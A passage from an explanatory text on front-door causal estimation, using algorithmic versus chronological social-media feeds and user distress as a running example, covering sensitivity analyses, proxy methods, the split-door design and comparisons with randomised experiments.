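Here x is the feed under study and X is the one the user chose. The analyst now only needs to predict which feed each user chose, once with exposure as an input and once without. In the running example, three-quarters of heavily exposed users are on the algorithmic feed, so a heavily exposed user on the chronological feed has r = (0.75/0.25) × (0.5/0.5) = 3, as before.

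We can use the same prediction to check whether a mediator is too detailed. If we can predict a user's feed from a list of slots with 99.9% certainty, some weights will approach 1,000.

### Effects that vary between users

An average effect of 0.04 could mean a small harm to everyone or a large harm to a few. Jung introduces two methods for estimating how the effect varies with recorded covariates.

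The FD-DR-Learner takes each user's contribution to the one-step estimate for the algorithmic feed, subtracts their contribution to the estimate for the chronological feed, and trains a model to use W to predict the difference. One user's difference is too noisy to estimate the effect on that user, but the average difference among users with the same W estimates the average effect on them.

For people with covariates W, the FD-R-Learner separately estimates how much the feed changes exposure and how much exposure changes distress. It averages the second estimate over the feeds those people choose, then multiplies the result by the first. This avoids dividing by small probabilities. The separate estimates also help explain a large effect, which could occur because the feed shows some users far more hostility or because some users are unusually sensitive to it.

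Jung used simulated data to compare the FD-DR-Learner and the FD-R-Learner with a baseline that puts machine-learning predictions directly into the front-door formula. Both learners had smaller errors as the sample grew, and they were less affected when Jung added noise to the underlying models. When overlap was weak, the FD-DR-Learner became much more variable, while the FD-R-Learner stayed stable. The theory covers only binary mediators and still assumes adequate overlap.

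Jung also applied the methods to American laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a seat belt, with belt use as the mediator. The estimated effect was a lower risk of death in over 95% of cases. This result is plausible but does not validate the methods, because nobody knows the true effect for each case. A state that passes such a law might also run a safety campaign, which could raise belt use by itself.

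Comparing users by a logged covariate can understate how much the effect varies with taste. In the earlier variation where hostile posts do less harm to people who enjoy conflict, the feed raises distress by 0.02 among those people and by 0.08 among everyone else. If the log contains only a clicking habit that matches taste for 80% of users, the estimated effects for the two habits will be 0.032 and 0.068. An analyst should also choose the groups to compare in advance, or find them in one half of the data and estimate their effects in the other, because the most extreme of many noisy estimates is usually exaggerated.

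### Feeds that change over time

For studies that last weeks, Breum and colleagues provide one-step and TMLE estimators for data in which treatment and mediator both change over time. Sjölander and Bellocco extended the front-door formula to such data in 2013 but offered only an estimator that substitutes fitted models into the formula.

For a feed, X_t could be the feed someone uses in week t and M_t the hostile posts in that week's top slots. The method compares using the algorithmic feed in every week with using the chronological feed in every week. In addition to overlap, it assumes that:

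- given past feeds, past slots and W, taste has no further influence on this week's slots;
- given taste, W and all the slots, the feeds have no other effect on distress;
- given taste and the recorded past, nothing else influences both this week's choice of feed and later distress.

Overlap becomes harder to achieve because the weights multiply from week to week. If the exposure rates in the running example applied independently each week, a chronological-feed user with heavy exposure in all six weeks would have a weight of 3⁶ = 729. Only about one chronological-feed user in 15,600 would have that history.

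Breum and colleagues simulated two time points with samples of 500 to 4,000. Both estimators stayed approximately unbiased when some of the models were wrong but not when all were, and TMLE had the smaller average error. In their peanut study, TMLE's 95% interval for the reduction in allergy risk was 5.3 to 10.2 percentage points. One of their main worries is that peanut in the home might affect both antibodies and allergy, and the interval does not account for this. The method requires a yes-or-no treatment at each time point, and they have not yet developed a way to test how sensitive its results are to a confounded mediator.

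#### When clicks carry taste into later slots

The first assumption is a serious problem for feeds, because the ranker responds to clicks, so a user's taste affects what appears in later slots. Adding clicks to the list of mediators doesn't help, because taste affects clicks directly.

Suppose users choose a feed once and keep it for two weeks. The choice depends on taste as before, and C = 1 means that a user often clicks on hostile posts in week one:

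P(M₁ = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4X

P(C = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3M₁ + 0.5U

P(M₂ = 1) = 0.3 + 0.5C on the algorithmic feed, and 0.2 on the chronological feed

P(Y = 1) = 0.10 + 0.05M₁ + 0.05M₂ + 0.30U

The true effect of the feed is 0.038. The longitudinal front-door formula without clicks gives 0.052 because it counts some of the week-two hostility caused by users' tastes as an effect of the feed.

If the log contains the clicks, a different formula gives the right answer:

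P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(m₁ | x) P(m₂ | x, m₁, c) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(c | x′, m₁) P(y | x′, m₁, c, m₂)

The first sum runs over m₁, c and m₂. The terms for the slots use x, the feed that the intervention imposes. The formula averages the terms for clicks and distress over x′, the feeds that people actually chose, because clicks and distress both depend on taste. The formula requires that taste affect later slots only through clicks and other recorded inputs, and that the feed setting affect clicks only through the slots. The second requirement fails if, for instance, the algorithmic feed plays videos automatically and the chronological one does not.

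### Repeated records and connected users

A log may contain one row per user per day, but 30 rows from one person contain less information than one row each from 30 people. If each of 10,000 users contributes 30 days, and the correlation between any two days for the same user is 0.5, the 300,000 rows contain about as much information as 300,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or 19,400, independent rows. Treating every row as independent would make the standard error about four times too small. The analyst should cluster standard errors by user or resample whole users in the bootstrap.

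Clustering can increase standard errors even in a very large dataset. When Bellemare and colleagues clustered rides by route and two-hour slot, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

Users also affect one another. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2017) calls it interference when one person's outcome depends on other people's treatments. Suppose a user's chance of distress rises by 0.05 times the share of their friends who use the algorithmic feed, perhaps because those friends become more quarrelsome in person. If the friends' feeds don't change what the user sees online, the front-door estimate is still 0.04, which is the effect of switching one person to the algorithmic feed and leaving everyone else alone. Switching everyone would raise the chance of distress by 0.09, so a regulator considering a ban would be using an estimate less than half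 the size of the effect it needs to know.

Friends share posts that the algorithm showed them. A friend who fills a user's feed with hostile posts in this way may also be hostile to the user in person. If so, the friend's behaviour is a common cause of exposure and distress, and the third front-door condition fails. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) notes more generally that hidden confounding can come from the traits of other people in a person's group as well as from the person's own.

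Researchers often assume partial interference, where people affect others in their own group, such as a school or village, but nobody outside it. They can then compare whole groups. Social networks rarely divide into such separate groups, and *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) notes that effects can travel along long chains of connections. *Auto-G-Computation of Causal Effects on a Network* (2017) shows that effects on a single connected network are identifiable in principle if there is no unmeasured confounding, which a front-door study cannot assume. Even then, standard errors are hard to calculate because the analyst observes only one network, in which any two connected people may have related outcomes.

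A feed study can reduce these problems by sampling people who are far apart in the network and including in W what their friends posted and which feeds those friends used before the choice. It should describe its result as the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. Estimating the effect of a ban would require data on groups with few outside ties, including some where most people use one feed and some where most use the other.

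## Testing the assumptions, and what to do when the mediator is confounded

An analyst with data beyond X, M and Y can detect some violations of the front-door conditions. For the rest, the analyst can work out how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion, or try to correct for the violation using proxies for taste.

### Why three variables are not enough

Any table of feed choice, exposure and distress could have come from a process that meets all three conditions. Suppose a hidden trait completely determines which feed each person picks. Exposure depends only on the feed, and distress depends only on the trait and exposure, both at the rates in the table. This process satisfies the front-door criterion and reproduces the table exactly, even if the table comes from the confounded version of the running example, where the estimate was 0.120 and the true effect 0.04. Guo,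 Benkeser and Nabi call such a model saturated, meaning that it places no restrictions on the observed data.

### The anchor test

*On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (Bhattacharya and Nabi, 2022) shows that a fourth variable, called an anchor, Z, can make the front-door conditions testable. Z precedes the choice of feed and either affects that choice or shares a cause with it. It must not affect distress except through the feed and exposure, and it must not share an unrecorded cause with distress.

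A default setting could serve as an anchor. Suppose a platform starts a random half of new accounts on the algorithmic feed (Z = 1) and the rest on the chronological one (Z = 0), and everyone can switch. The default changes the choice of 20% of users:

P(X = 1) = 0.1 + 0.6U + 0.2Z

On average across the two defaults, 80% of people with the taste for conflict and 20% of everyone else choose the algorithmic feed, as in the running example.

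If someone set everyone's exposure from outside, the default could no longer affect distress, because its only route runs through exposure. The analyst can imitate this by dividing the joint distribution by the probability of each user's exposure:

P(z, x, m, y) / P(m | x, z)

In these reweighted data, Z and Y should be independent. This is called a Verma constraint, and it means that the following sum is the same for every value of z:

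Σ_x′ P(x′ | z) P(y | z, x′, m)

The table gives this sum, a weighted distress rate, for three versions of the example:

| Version | Heavy exposure, Z = 0 | Heavy exposure, Z = 1 | No heavy exposure, Z = 0 | No heavy exposure, Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions hold | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Feed also costs sleep, adding 0.05 to distress | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| Taste also raises exposure by 0.30 | 0.437 | 0.410 | 0.225 | 0.215 |

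The rates match across defaults only when the conditions hold. The weighting is needed because among users with the same feed and exposure, distress differs between defaults by 0.0375 even in the first row. People who chose the algorithmic feed against the default are especially likely to have the taste for conflict.

The analyst fits a weighted regression of distress on exposure, then tests whether adding the anchor improves the fit. The weights can be the ratios r from the one-step estimator, with Z among the covariates. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi have since developed versions of the test that allow machine-learning models, including a doubly robust one.

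#### What passing and failing mean

Bhattacharya and Nabi prove that the effect is identifiable from the log if the constraint holds, M is a mediator, Z is related to the choice of feed, and Z is related to distress among people with the same feed and exposure. They also assume faithfulness, which rules out violations that happen to cancel. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), which weights the estimates from several candidate causal models, makes the same assumption when it uses Verma constraints to judge those models. Near-cancellation is also a practical worry, because the two faults in the table push the rates in opposite directions. A feed with both faults would show almost no gap among users without heavy exposure.

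A failed test may mean that the front-door conditions are false or that the anchor is a bad one. For example, if a platform changed its default for all new accounts in March, people who joined before and after the change might differ in distress because of the news or the season. Switching existing users to a new default could itself annoy them. Past clicks would make a poor anchor because taste affects both clicks and distress.

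An invalid model can also pass the test because the sample is too small. The sleep effect of 0.05 produces a gap of only 0.01 between defaults, because the default moves a fifth of users. Detecting that gap with 80% probability would take roughly 80,000 completed surveys. In simulations by Bhattacharya and Nabi, the tests accepted about 95% of valid models once samples were reasonably large, and accepted fewer invalid ones as samples grew. With 5,000 observations, the average bias was 0.04 when the tests accepted a valid model and 0.28 when they accepted an invalid one.

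Their real-data example is less reassuring. Using the Framingham Heart Study, they took smoking as the treatment, high blood pressure as the mediator, heart disease as the outcome and earlier high blood pressure as the anchor. The test detected no violation (p = 0.5), and the front-door estimate was that smoking raises heart disease risk by 1.4 percentage points. But smoking also damages arteries and promotes clotting without raising blood pressure, so full mediation is almost certainly false and the test probably missed a violation.

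A randomly assigned default is also an instrument, a variable that changes the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Dividing its effect on distress by its effect on the choice of feed gives 0.008/0.2 = 0.04 in the running example, without using the mediator. With 10,000 users, the standard error would be about 0.045, compared with 0.004 for the front-door estimate. An analyst with such a default should report both estimates. In the sleep example, the instrument would correctly give 0.09 in a large enough sample, while the front-door formula would still give 0.04.

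### Placebo outcomes

The feed cannot affect how distressed someone was before choosing it, so if an analyst replaces Y with earlier distress in the front-door formula, the estimate should be zero, apart from sampling error. A clearly nonzero estimate means that exposed and unexposed people on the same feed already differed.

If taste affected earlier distress just as it affects later distress, the placebo estimate would be 0.062 in the version of the example where taste also raises exposure by 0.30. That is the same harm that the formula falsely estimated when hostile posts caused none, and with 10,000 users it would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

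The first link can also have a placebo test. If everyone used the chronological feed before choosing a feed, the analyst can check whether those who later chose the algorithmic feed were already seeing more hostile posts. In the same example, their rate of heavy exposure would have been 0.18 higher than other users', which equals the error in the first link.

Correcting each link separately works here. The first link becomes 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40, the second becomes 0.207 − 0.107 = 0.10, and their product is the true 0.04. Subtracting the placebo from the main estimate gives 0.120 − 0.062 = 0.058, which is still too high because the first link remains wrong. Correcting the links separately assumes that taste has the same influence on exposure and distress before and after the choice, which is a strong assumption when the ranker keeps learning.

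A placebo test that uses earlier distress as the outcome cannot detect confounding from a week of bad news that arrives later, or an effect of the feed that does not pass through hostile posts. If W includes the earlier distress score, adjustment will force the placebo estimate to zero, so the analyst needs a score from an even earlier survey.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When tests leave room for doubt, an analyst can calculate how much confounding it would take to remove the estimate. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, provide a convenient formula. The Baron–Kenny approach uses the same two regressions as the linear front-door estimate, and their hidden cause may affect treatment, mediator and outcome. For the second link, the size of the bias is

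√[R²_Y × R²_M / (1 − R²_M)] × sd(Y | X, M) / sd(M | X)

R²_M is the share of variation in exposure that the hidden cause explains among users of the same feed. R²_Y is the share of variation in distress that the hidden cause explains among users with the same feed and exposure. The standard deviations (sd) come from the data.

In the original running example, they are 0.438 for distress and 0.447 for exposure. A hidden cause would have to explain about 9.7% of the remaining variation in both to produce the whole second link of 0.10. About 8% would bring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to zero. To remove the first link, a hidden cause would have to explain 36% of the variation in feed choice and in exposure. Zhang and Ding call the lowest threshold for removing a link the robustness value, which is 9.7% here.

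That is less protection than it may sound, because even a strong cause can explain little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome. The taste for conflict raises the probability of distress by 0.30, yet it explains only 7.5% of the variation that remains after accounting for feed and exposure. In the version where taste raises exposure by 0.30, it explains about 9% of the variation in exposure within feeds, which was enough to triple the estimate.

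#### The formula applied to shared rides

In the Chicago ride-sharing study, nobody could share a ride without authorising it, so the first link, from authorising to being matched, is the match rate of 0.70. Only the second link, from being matched to tipping, can be confounded. Without control variables, its estimate was −0.0057. Among riders who authorised sharing, the standard deviations were about 0.283 for tipping and 0.458 for being matched. With these values, a hidden cause that explained 0.9% of the variation in both would reduce the estimate to zero.

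The study's main claim, however, was that sharing explains little of the gap in tips. For sharing to explain the whole naive gap of 0.117, its effect on tipping would have to be 0.117/0.70 = 0.167. To hide an effect this large, a hidden cause would have to explain about 23% of the variation in both matching and tipping. Confounding of the mediator could therefore easily change the sign of the small estimate, but it could hardly hide a large effect. A direct effect of authorising a shared ride on tipping could still hide a large effect of sharing.

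#### Other mediation methods

Many methods for mediation start from a treatment that is unrelated to the hidden cause. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, describe the hidden cause with two risk ratios. One is the most it can multiply the risk of the outcome, and the other is the strongest association between treatment and hidden cause that conditioning on the mediator creates. If these are R₁ and R₂, confounding can distort an effect by at most a factor of

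R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

If both ratios are 2, the factor is 1.33. The method needs no model of the hidden cause, but it assumes that recorded covariates remove all confounding between treatment and outcome, an assumption that fails in the settings where researchers use the front-door criterion.

Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, offer a way to choose plausible limits. For people with the same treatment and mediator value, they bound the error in the average outcome by

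σ√[k(g − 1)]

Here σ is the outcome's remaining standard deviation, and k is the share of the remaining variance that the hidden cause may explain. The cap g limits how much more common any type of person can be at one mediator value than in the treatment group as a whole.

An experiment with 265 people tested how the framing of immigration news affects perceived harm from immigration, measured from 2 to 8. The estimated effect through emotional reactions was 0.59, and σ was about 1.47. With k = 0.25 and g = 1.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.23 in each of two terms, which leaves a lower limit of about 0.13. With g = 1.25, the limit falls below zero. A feed could easily exceed these values. In the confounded running example, 64% of heavily exposed chronological-feed users have the taste for conflict, compared with 20% of all users of that feed. The ratio is 3.2, so g would have to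 be at least that large.

Their method requires a randomised treatment and targets natural effects, which combine a person's outcome under one treatment with the mediator value under the other. An analyst could adapt the bound to the second front-door link, where every comparison is within one feed, but would have to account separately for confounding in the first link. By contrast, *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden common causes of treatment and mediator, and of treatment and outcome, but not of mediator and outcome. Zhang and Ding's formula is the most useful of these starting points for a feed.

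### Repairing the estimate with two proxies

If taste drives exposure, the analyst may still be able to identify the feed's effect on distress with two imperfect measures of taste. Guo, Wen and Shpitser published such a method in July 2026. It allows a hidden variable U, here taste, to affect feed choice, exposure and distress. It also allows other hidden causes, for which there are no proxies, to affect both feed choice and distress.

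Call the proxies A and B. The first of the paper's three sets of assumptions requires these independences:

- Among people with the same taste, feed and exposure, A is unrelated to distress.
- Among people with the same taste, B is unrelated to feed, exposure and A.
- Among people with the same taste and feed, A is unrelated to exposure and B.

A may therefore be related to the feed, and B to distress, in ways that taste does not explain.

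The method also requires completeness, which means that A varies enough with taste to distinguish every kind of taste that matters. With two kinds of taste, a yes-or-no proxy is enough as long as the mix of tastes differs between its values. With five, A needs at least five values. Nobody can test completeness from the data, because taste is hidden.

#### What the bridge functions do

A bridge function replaces the unobserved U with the observed B. The first one, h₁, solves

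P(y | a, x, m) = Σ_b h₁(y, x, m, b) P(b | a, x, m)

The confounded running example shows how this works. Let A and B each match a person's taste 80% of the time, with independent errors. Heavily exposed users of the algorithmic feed then look like this:

| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with B = 1 | 0.778 | 0.575 |
| Distress | 0.489 | 0.388 |

Within this group, A is related to B and to distress only through taste. Distress is 0.102 higher where the share with B = 1 is 0.203 higher, a slope of 0.5. The line through the two points is 0.10 + 0.5 × (share with B = 1), so h₁ is 0.60 for people with B = 1 and 0.10 for people with B = 0. No group in the data has a distress rate of 0.60. The difference between the bridge function's values for B = 1 and B = 0 is exaggerated, which compensates for B's errors.

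Half the population has B = 1, so the distress rate if everyone had heavy exposure would be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The same calculation with no one heavily exposed gives 0.25. The second link is therefore 0.10, as it should be.

A second bridge function, h₀, corrects the link from feed to exposure in a similar way. It solves

Σ_b,m h₁(y, x′, m, b) P(b, m | a, x) = Σ_b h₀(y, b, x′, x) P(b | a, x)

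and the final formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_x′,b h₀(y, b, x′, x) P(b, x′)

In the example, this correction restores exposure rates of 0.6 and 0.2. The estimated effect is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, whereas the ordinary front-door estimate was 0.120.

The paper's second set of assumptions lets A affect exposure and B be related to the feed, but requires A to be unrelated to the choice of feed among people with the same taste. The third set permits fewer causal structures but recovers the whole joint distribution, including the hidden groups, but not which group is which.

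#### Simulation results

Guo, Wen and Shpitser tested the methods on simulated data that satisfied all three sets of assumptions. In a simulation with yes-or-no variables, the true effect was 0.258. The table gives the average estimate, with its standard deviation across simulated datasets in brackets:

| Sample size | Ordinary front-door | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
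| 1,000 | 0.159 (0.015) | 0.231 (0.122) | 0.237 (0.097) | 0.163 (0.093) |
| 3,000 | 0.161 (0.008) | 0.259 (0.027) | 0.259 (0.025) | 0.242 (0.061) |
| 6,000 | 0.161 (0.006) | 0.257 (0.020) | 0.258 (0.020) | 0.249 (0.052) |

With 3,000 people or more, the proxy methods removed most or all of the bias. With 1,000, their estimates varied so much that their typical error was at least as large as that of the biased front-door estimate. A more elaborate estimator for the third set gave an average estimate of 260 billion at that size, because it sometimes divided by numbers close to zero. At larger sizes, it had the advantage of tolerating a badly wrong mediator model.

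In a second simulation, which mixed variable types, the true effect was 0.169 and the ordinary front-door estimate was about 0.30. With 6,000 people, the proxy methods' average estimates were between 0.164 and 0.168. Neither simulation shows what happens when a proxy breaks the assumptions, which is the main danger in a real feed.

#### Which records could serve as proxies?

The table considers some proxies that a feed study might use:

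| Candidate | Role | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, from before the choice, about enjoying arguments | B | Plausibly, if the ranker never receives the answers |
| Combative videos watched on another company's service | A | Plausibly, if the ranker has no access to the record and the videos do not cause distress themselves |
| Follows and past clicks on the same platform | A | Not under the first set, because the ranker uses them; possibly under the second |
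| Muting and replying during the study | A or B | No, because exposure affects both |
| Another question in the same survey as B | A | Doubtful, because a passing mood could affect both answers |

Every platform has records of past clicks. In the earlier analysis, adjusting for them corrected only the part of taste's influence that ran through the ranker. Used as proxy A under the second set of assumptions, they could also help correct for taste's influence on scrolling. But this requires past clicks to be related to the choice of feed only through taste, and someone might leave the algorithmic feed because their past clicks had filled it with quarrels.

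The first set can fail in a similar way. Suppose loneliness affects both feed choice and distress, and watching combative videos elsewhere encourages people to choose the algorithmic feed. Feed choice is then a collider, so the videos and loneliness become related among users of that feed. This makes Proxy A related to distress, which violates the first independence assumption.

If two proxies share an error, the method corrects too little. In the worked example, suppose a passing mood affected both survey answers and widened the gap in B from 0.203 to 0.30. The rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.34, and the calculation would attribute less distress to taste than it should.

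The analyst can check that A and B are related among people with the same feed and exposure, since barely related proxies will give unstable estimates. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with a third proxy. Different answers would show that at least one proxy is bad, but proxies with the same fault could also give similar answers.

### The split-door criterion

If no mediator or proxy is credible, a different design may still answer part of the question. *Split-Door Criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) estimated how much traffic Amazon's recommendations cause. A click does not prove that the recommendation caused the visit, because someone who views a novel and clicks on a recommendation for another book by the same author might have searched for that book anyway.

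Their method splits the outcome into two parts. X is the number of daily visits to a product, Y_R is the number of visits to a recommended product through the recommendation, and Y_D is the number of visits to that recommended product by other routes, such as search. If shared demand drives traffic to both products, X and Y_D should move together. The method keeps only periods in which they appear independent and treats the click-through rate in those periods as causal:

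P(Y_R | do(x)) = P(Y_R | x)

The main assumption, connectedness, is that every hidden cause of X and Y_R also affects Y_D. This is plausible for products people can easily find by searching. Like the anchor test, the method also assumes that hidden influences do not happen to cancel each other out.

The data covered 23.4 million Amazon page visits between September 2013 and May 2014 by 2.1 million users who had installed the Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing. Of more than 114,000 combinations of a product pair and a 15-day period, over 7,000 passed a strict independence test. The causal click-through rate was 2.6%, compared with a naive rate of 9.6%. Depending on the product category, 50% to 80% of the visits credited to recommendations would have happened without them, so click-through rates overstated the effect by a factor of two to five.

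Passing the test does not guarantee independence, because the test can easily miss a weak relationship in 15 days of data. A looser threshold produced more than 20,000 cases, but Sharma and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of those were invalid. The test also cannot detect a hidden cause that affects recommended visits but not direct ones. Sharma and colleagues added artificial confounding of this kind and recalculated the estimate, which changed most when the added cause strongly affected both X and Y_R.

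The Amazon result is about traffic, and more traffic is not in itself a harm. Distress is hard to split in the same way, because a K6 score has no separate part that the feed could not have affected. An analyst could split hostile replies into those posted from the feed and those posted after a search, but an argument in the feed may prompt someone to search for another. The design is more promising for exposure to hostile content. If a video platform recorded whether people reached hostile channels through recommendations or on their own, the method could estimate how many of those visits the recommendations caused, but not whether the visits distressed anyone.

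## Comparing front-door estimates with experiments

A randomised experiment can reveal errors that no test on a log would find, because random assignment makes what people see independent of their tastes. Economists have judged statistical methods against experiments since 1986, when Robert LaLonde tried to reproduce the results of a randomised job-training programme using non-experimental comparison groups. His benchmark was imprecise. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a review of four decades of such work, gives the experimental effect on men's earnings as $886 with a standard error of $476. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,800, so a method's estimate could differ from the experimental one by $800 and still appear to agree with it.

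### What makes a fair comparison

The front-door analysis and the experiment have to estimate the same effect, for the same population, treatment, outcome and period. Otherwise, their estimates can differ even if both are correct. In the earlier example, where the people most vulnerable to hostile posts avoided the algorithmic feed, the effect averaged 0.048 among users who chose that feed and 0.075 among all users. An experiment on a random sample of users would give 0.075, and an analyst might wrongly reject a front-door estimate of 0.048.

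The two studies can measure different treatments even when they name the same two feeds. If a fifth of each experimental group immediately switches to the other feed, the groups differ by only 60 percentage points in which feed they use. Comparing the groups as assigned would then give an effect of 0.024 instead of 0.04. Differences in outcome or period also matter. A survey of mood after one week of an election campaign is a poor check on K6 scores after six quiet weeks.

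The experiment also has to be large enough to detect an error in the front-door estimate. In the running example, an experiment that assigned 500 people to each feed would have a standard error of about 0.029. The confounded front-door estimate is 0.120 and the true effect is 0.04, and the experiment would detect the difference about three times in four. In the example where the feed also reduces sleep, the front-door estimate is 0.04 and the true effect is 0.09, and the same experiment would detect the difference only about two times in five.

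Which part of a front-door estimate an experiment can check depends on what it randomises:

| What the experiment assigns | What it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feed (X) | The whole effect, and the link from feed to exposure if it records exposure | Whether exposure is what causes the harm |
| Exposure to hostile posts (M) | The link from exposure to harm | The link from feed to exposure, and any route that bypasses exposure |
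| Both, independently | Both links and full mediation | What would happen if everyone's feed changed |

### The job-training benchmark

The best-known comparison of front-door estimates with an experiment is in Glynn and Kashin's *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (2018). It uses the National JTPA Study, an evaluation of a US job-training programme for poor people. According to *More Powerful Multiple Testing in Randomized Experiments with Non-Compliance* (2016), the study took about 20,000 people who applied for training in 16 local areas between 1987 and 1989. It randomly allowed some of them to join the programme and barred the rest for 18 months. The study also followed people who were eligible but had never applied, and analysts can use them as a non-experimental comparison group.

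The treatment is signing up, the mediator is actually enrolling, and the outcome is earnings over the next 18 months. Among adult men who signed up and were accepted, 42.7% never enrolled. As in the earlier job-training example, the front-door estimate is the enrolment rate multiplied by the difference in earnings between men who enrolled and men who did not. The experimental control group provides the benchmark for checking this estimate.

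Gupta, Lipton and Childers (2020) also analysed these data in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Observed Confounders and Mediators*, with 3,155 people who had signed up and 1,236 who had not. The experimental effect was $862.74. They report a variance of 40,900 for the front-door estimate and a mean squared error of 75,300. Since the mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the gap between estimate and benchmark, the gap was about $185. Glynn and Kashin found the front-door estimate was too high, so it must have been roughly $1,050. It fell within the experiment's 95% confidence interval.

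This is a good result, but the standard error of the front-door estimate was about $200, so the data are compatible with no bias or with a bias of more than $500. When recorded facts such as age, race and location were added, two flexible estimators came within about $40 of the benchmark, while a linear one was still about $190 away.

For men who were or had been married, Glynn and Kashin checked front-door estimates against ordinary regressions that compared people who signed up with people who did not. They used several sets of covariates, and the front-door estimate was closer to the benchmark with every set. The regressions gave estimates that were too low when they controlled for combinations of age, race and location, and too high once they included past earnings, while the front-door estimates barely changed.

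Glynn and Kashin, as quoted by Bellemare and colleagues, state that the front-door assumptions "will not hold for job training programs". Men who turn up for training are probably more diligent than men who don't, and diligence also raises earnings, so it confounds the mediator (attendance) and the outcome (earnings).

To correct for this, they subtracted the earnings gap that existed between the two groups before training, which brought the estimate slightly closer to the benchmark. This is like using earlier distress to correct the link from hostile posts to distress. They also tried subtracting the front-door estimate for men who had never married, for whom other research suggested training had a smaller effect. If that effect was positive but small, the subtraction removes too much and gives a lower bound, while the uncorrected estimate gives an upper bound. The benchmark fell between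 the two bounds with every set of covariates.

The method did much worse in Glynn and Kashin's other application, where they studied whether early voting in Florida raised turnout in 2008. Among people who had voted early in 2006, they compared turnout for the whole group with turnout for those who did not vote early in 2008. They called the estimates implausibly large, so they relied on differences between groups of voters and did not interpret the front-door estimates themselves. The mediator, early voting in 2008, is almost part of the outcome, since anyone who votes early has voted. Low mood is almost part of distress in the same way.

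### How biased estimates can agree with experiments

Glynn and Kashin derived formulas for the error in each method. Fosse (2016), in *Front-Door Adjustment*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, presents a simple version for cases where only treated people can have the mediator and the hidden cause U takes two values. Within a group of people with the same recorded covariates, the errors in the estimated effect on the treated are

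naive bias = β × [P(U = 1 | X = 1) − P(U = 1 | X = 0)]

front-door bias = β × [P(U = 1 | X = 1) − P(U = 1 | X = 1, M = 0)] − D

Here β is the effect of U on the outcome, and D is the average direct effect of the treatment on treated people who did not have the mediator. For job training, the naive bias depends on how much more diligent applicants are than non-applicants, while the front-door bias depends on how much more diligent they are than applicants who never enrolled. If D is zero, the front-door estimate is less biased whenever the second difference is smaller.

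Glynn and Kashin also showed that the bracket in the front-door formula equals the proportion of treated people who had the mediator, multiplied by the difference in U between those who had it and those who did not. Low enrolment therefore reduces the bias, but it also reduces the effect the analyst is trying to estimate.

To apply the formulas to feeds, suppose that only the algorithmic feed contains heavy hostile exposure, which reaches 75% of its users who have a taste for conflict and 45% of those who do not. As before, the taste adds 0.30 to the chance of distress and heavy exposure adds 0.10. The true effect on users of the algorithmic feed is 0.069. The taste is present in 80% of all users on that feed, 64.5% of its users without heavy exposure, and 20% of people on the chronological feed. The naive bias is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.18, and the front-door bias is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.645)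 = 0.046. The front-door estimate is 0.115, which is too high but much closer to the true effect than the naive estimate of 0.249.

Suppose the algorithmic feed also reduces users' sleep, which adds 0.05 to their chance of distress. The true effect rises to 0.119, but the front-door estimate stays at 0.115. The estimate is now almost exactly right because two errors nearly cancel: taste confounds exposure, and a second route bypasses it. An experiment that randomised the feed would confirm the estimate. But the analyst would attribute the whole 0.115 to hostile posts, which cause only 0.069, so removing them would reduce distress by less than expected. Experiments that check each link separately are therefore more informative than one that checks only the total.

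### What randomised studies of feeds have found

No published study seems to have produced a front-door estimate of feed harm, let alone compared one with an experiment. But several experiments have randomised part of the chain from feed to harm, and their results are a guide to what a credible front-door estimate would look like.

#### Hostile posts and hostility

The clearest evidence about hostility comes from a study that Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski, Chenyan Jia and colleagues published in *Science* in November 2025. Without X's help, they built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on the platform as they loaded (Becker, 2025, *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*). A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people saw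 either more or fewer of these posts for one week.

People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan animosity rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This experiment randomises M, exposure to hostile posts, and leaves everyone on the same platform. An analyst can use it to check a front-door study's estimate of how this exposure affects hostility, but only if they know how many hostile posts the extension added or removed, because a feed that changed exposure by half as much would presumably have a smaller effect. The experiment doesn't measure how much exposure differs between the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

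#### Recommended videos and policy attitudes

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, found much smaller effects. They built a site that resembled YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they altered more than 130,000 recommendations to give some people politically balanced choices and others slanted ones. Participants chose what to watch, and the slanted recommendations had only limited effects on their policy views.

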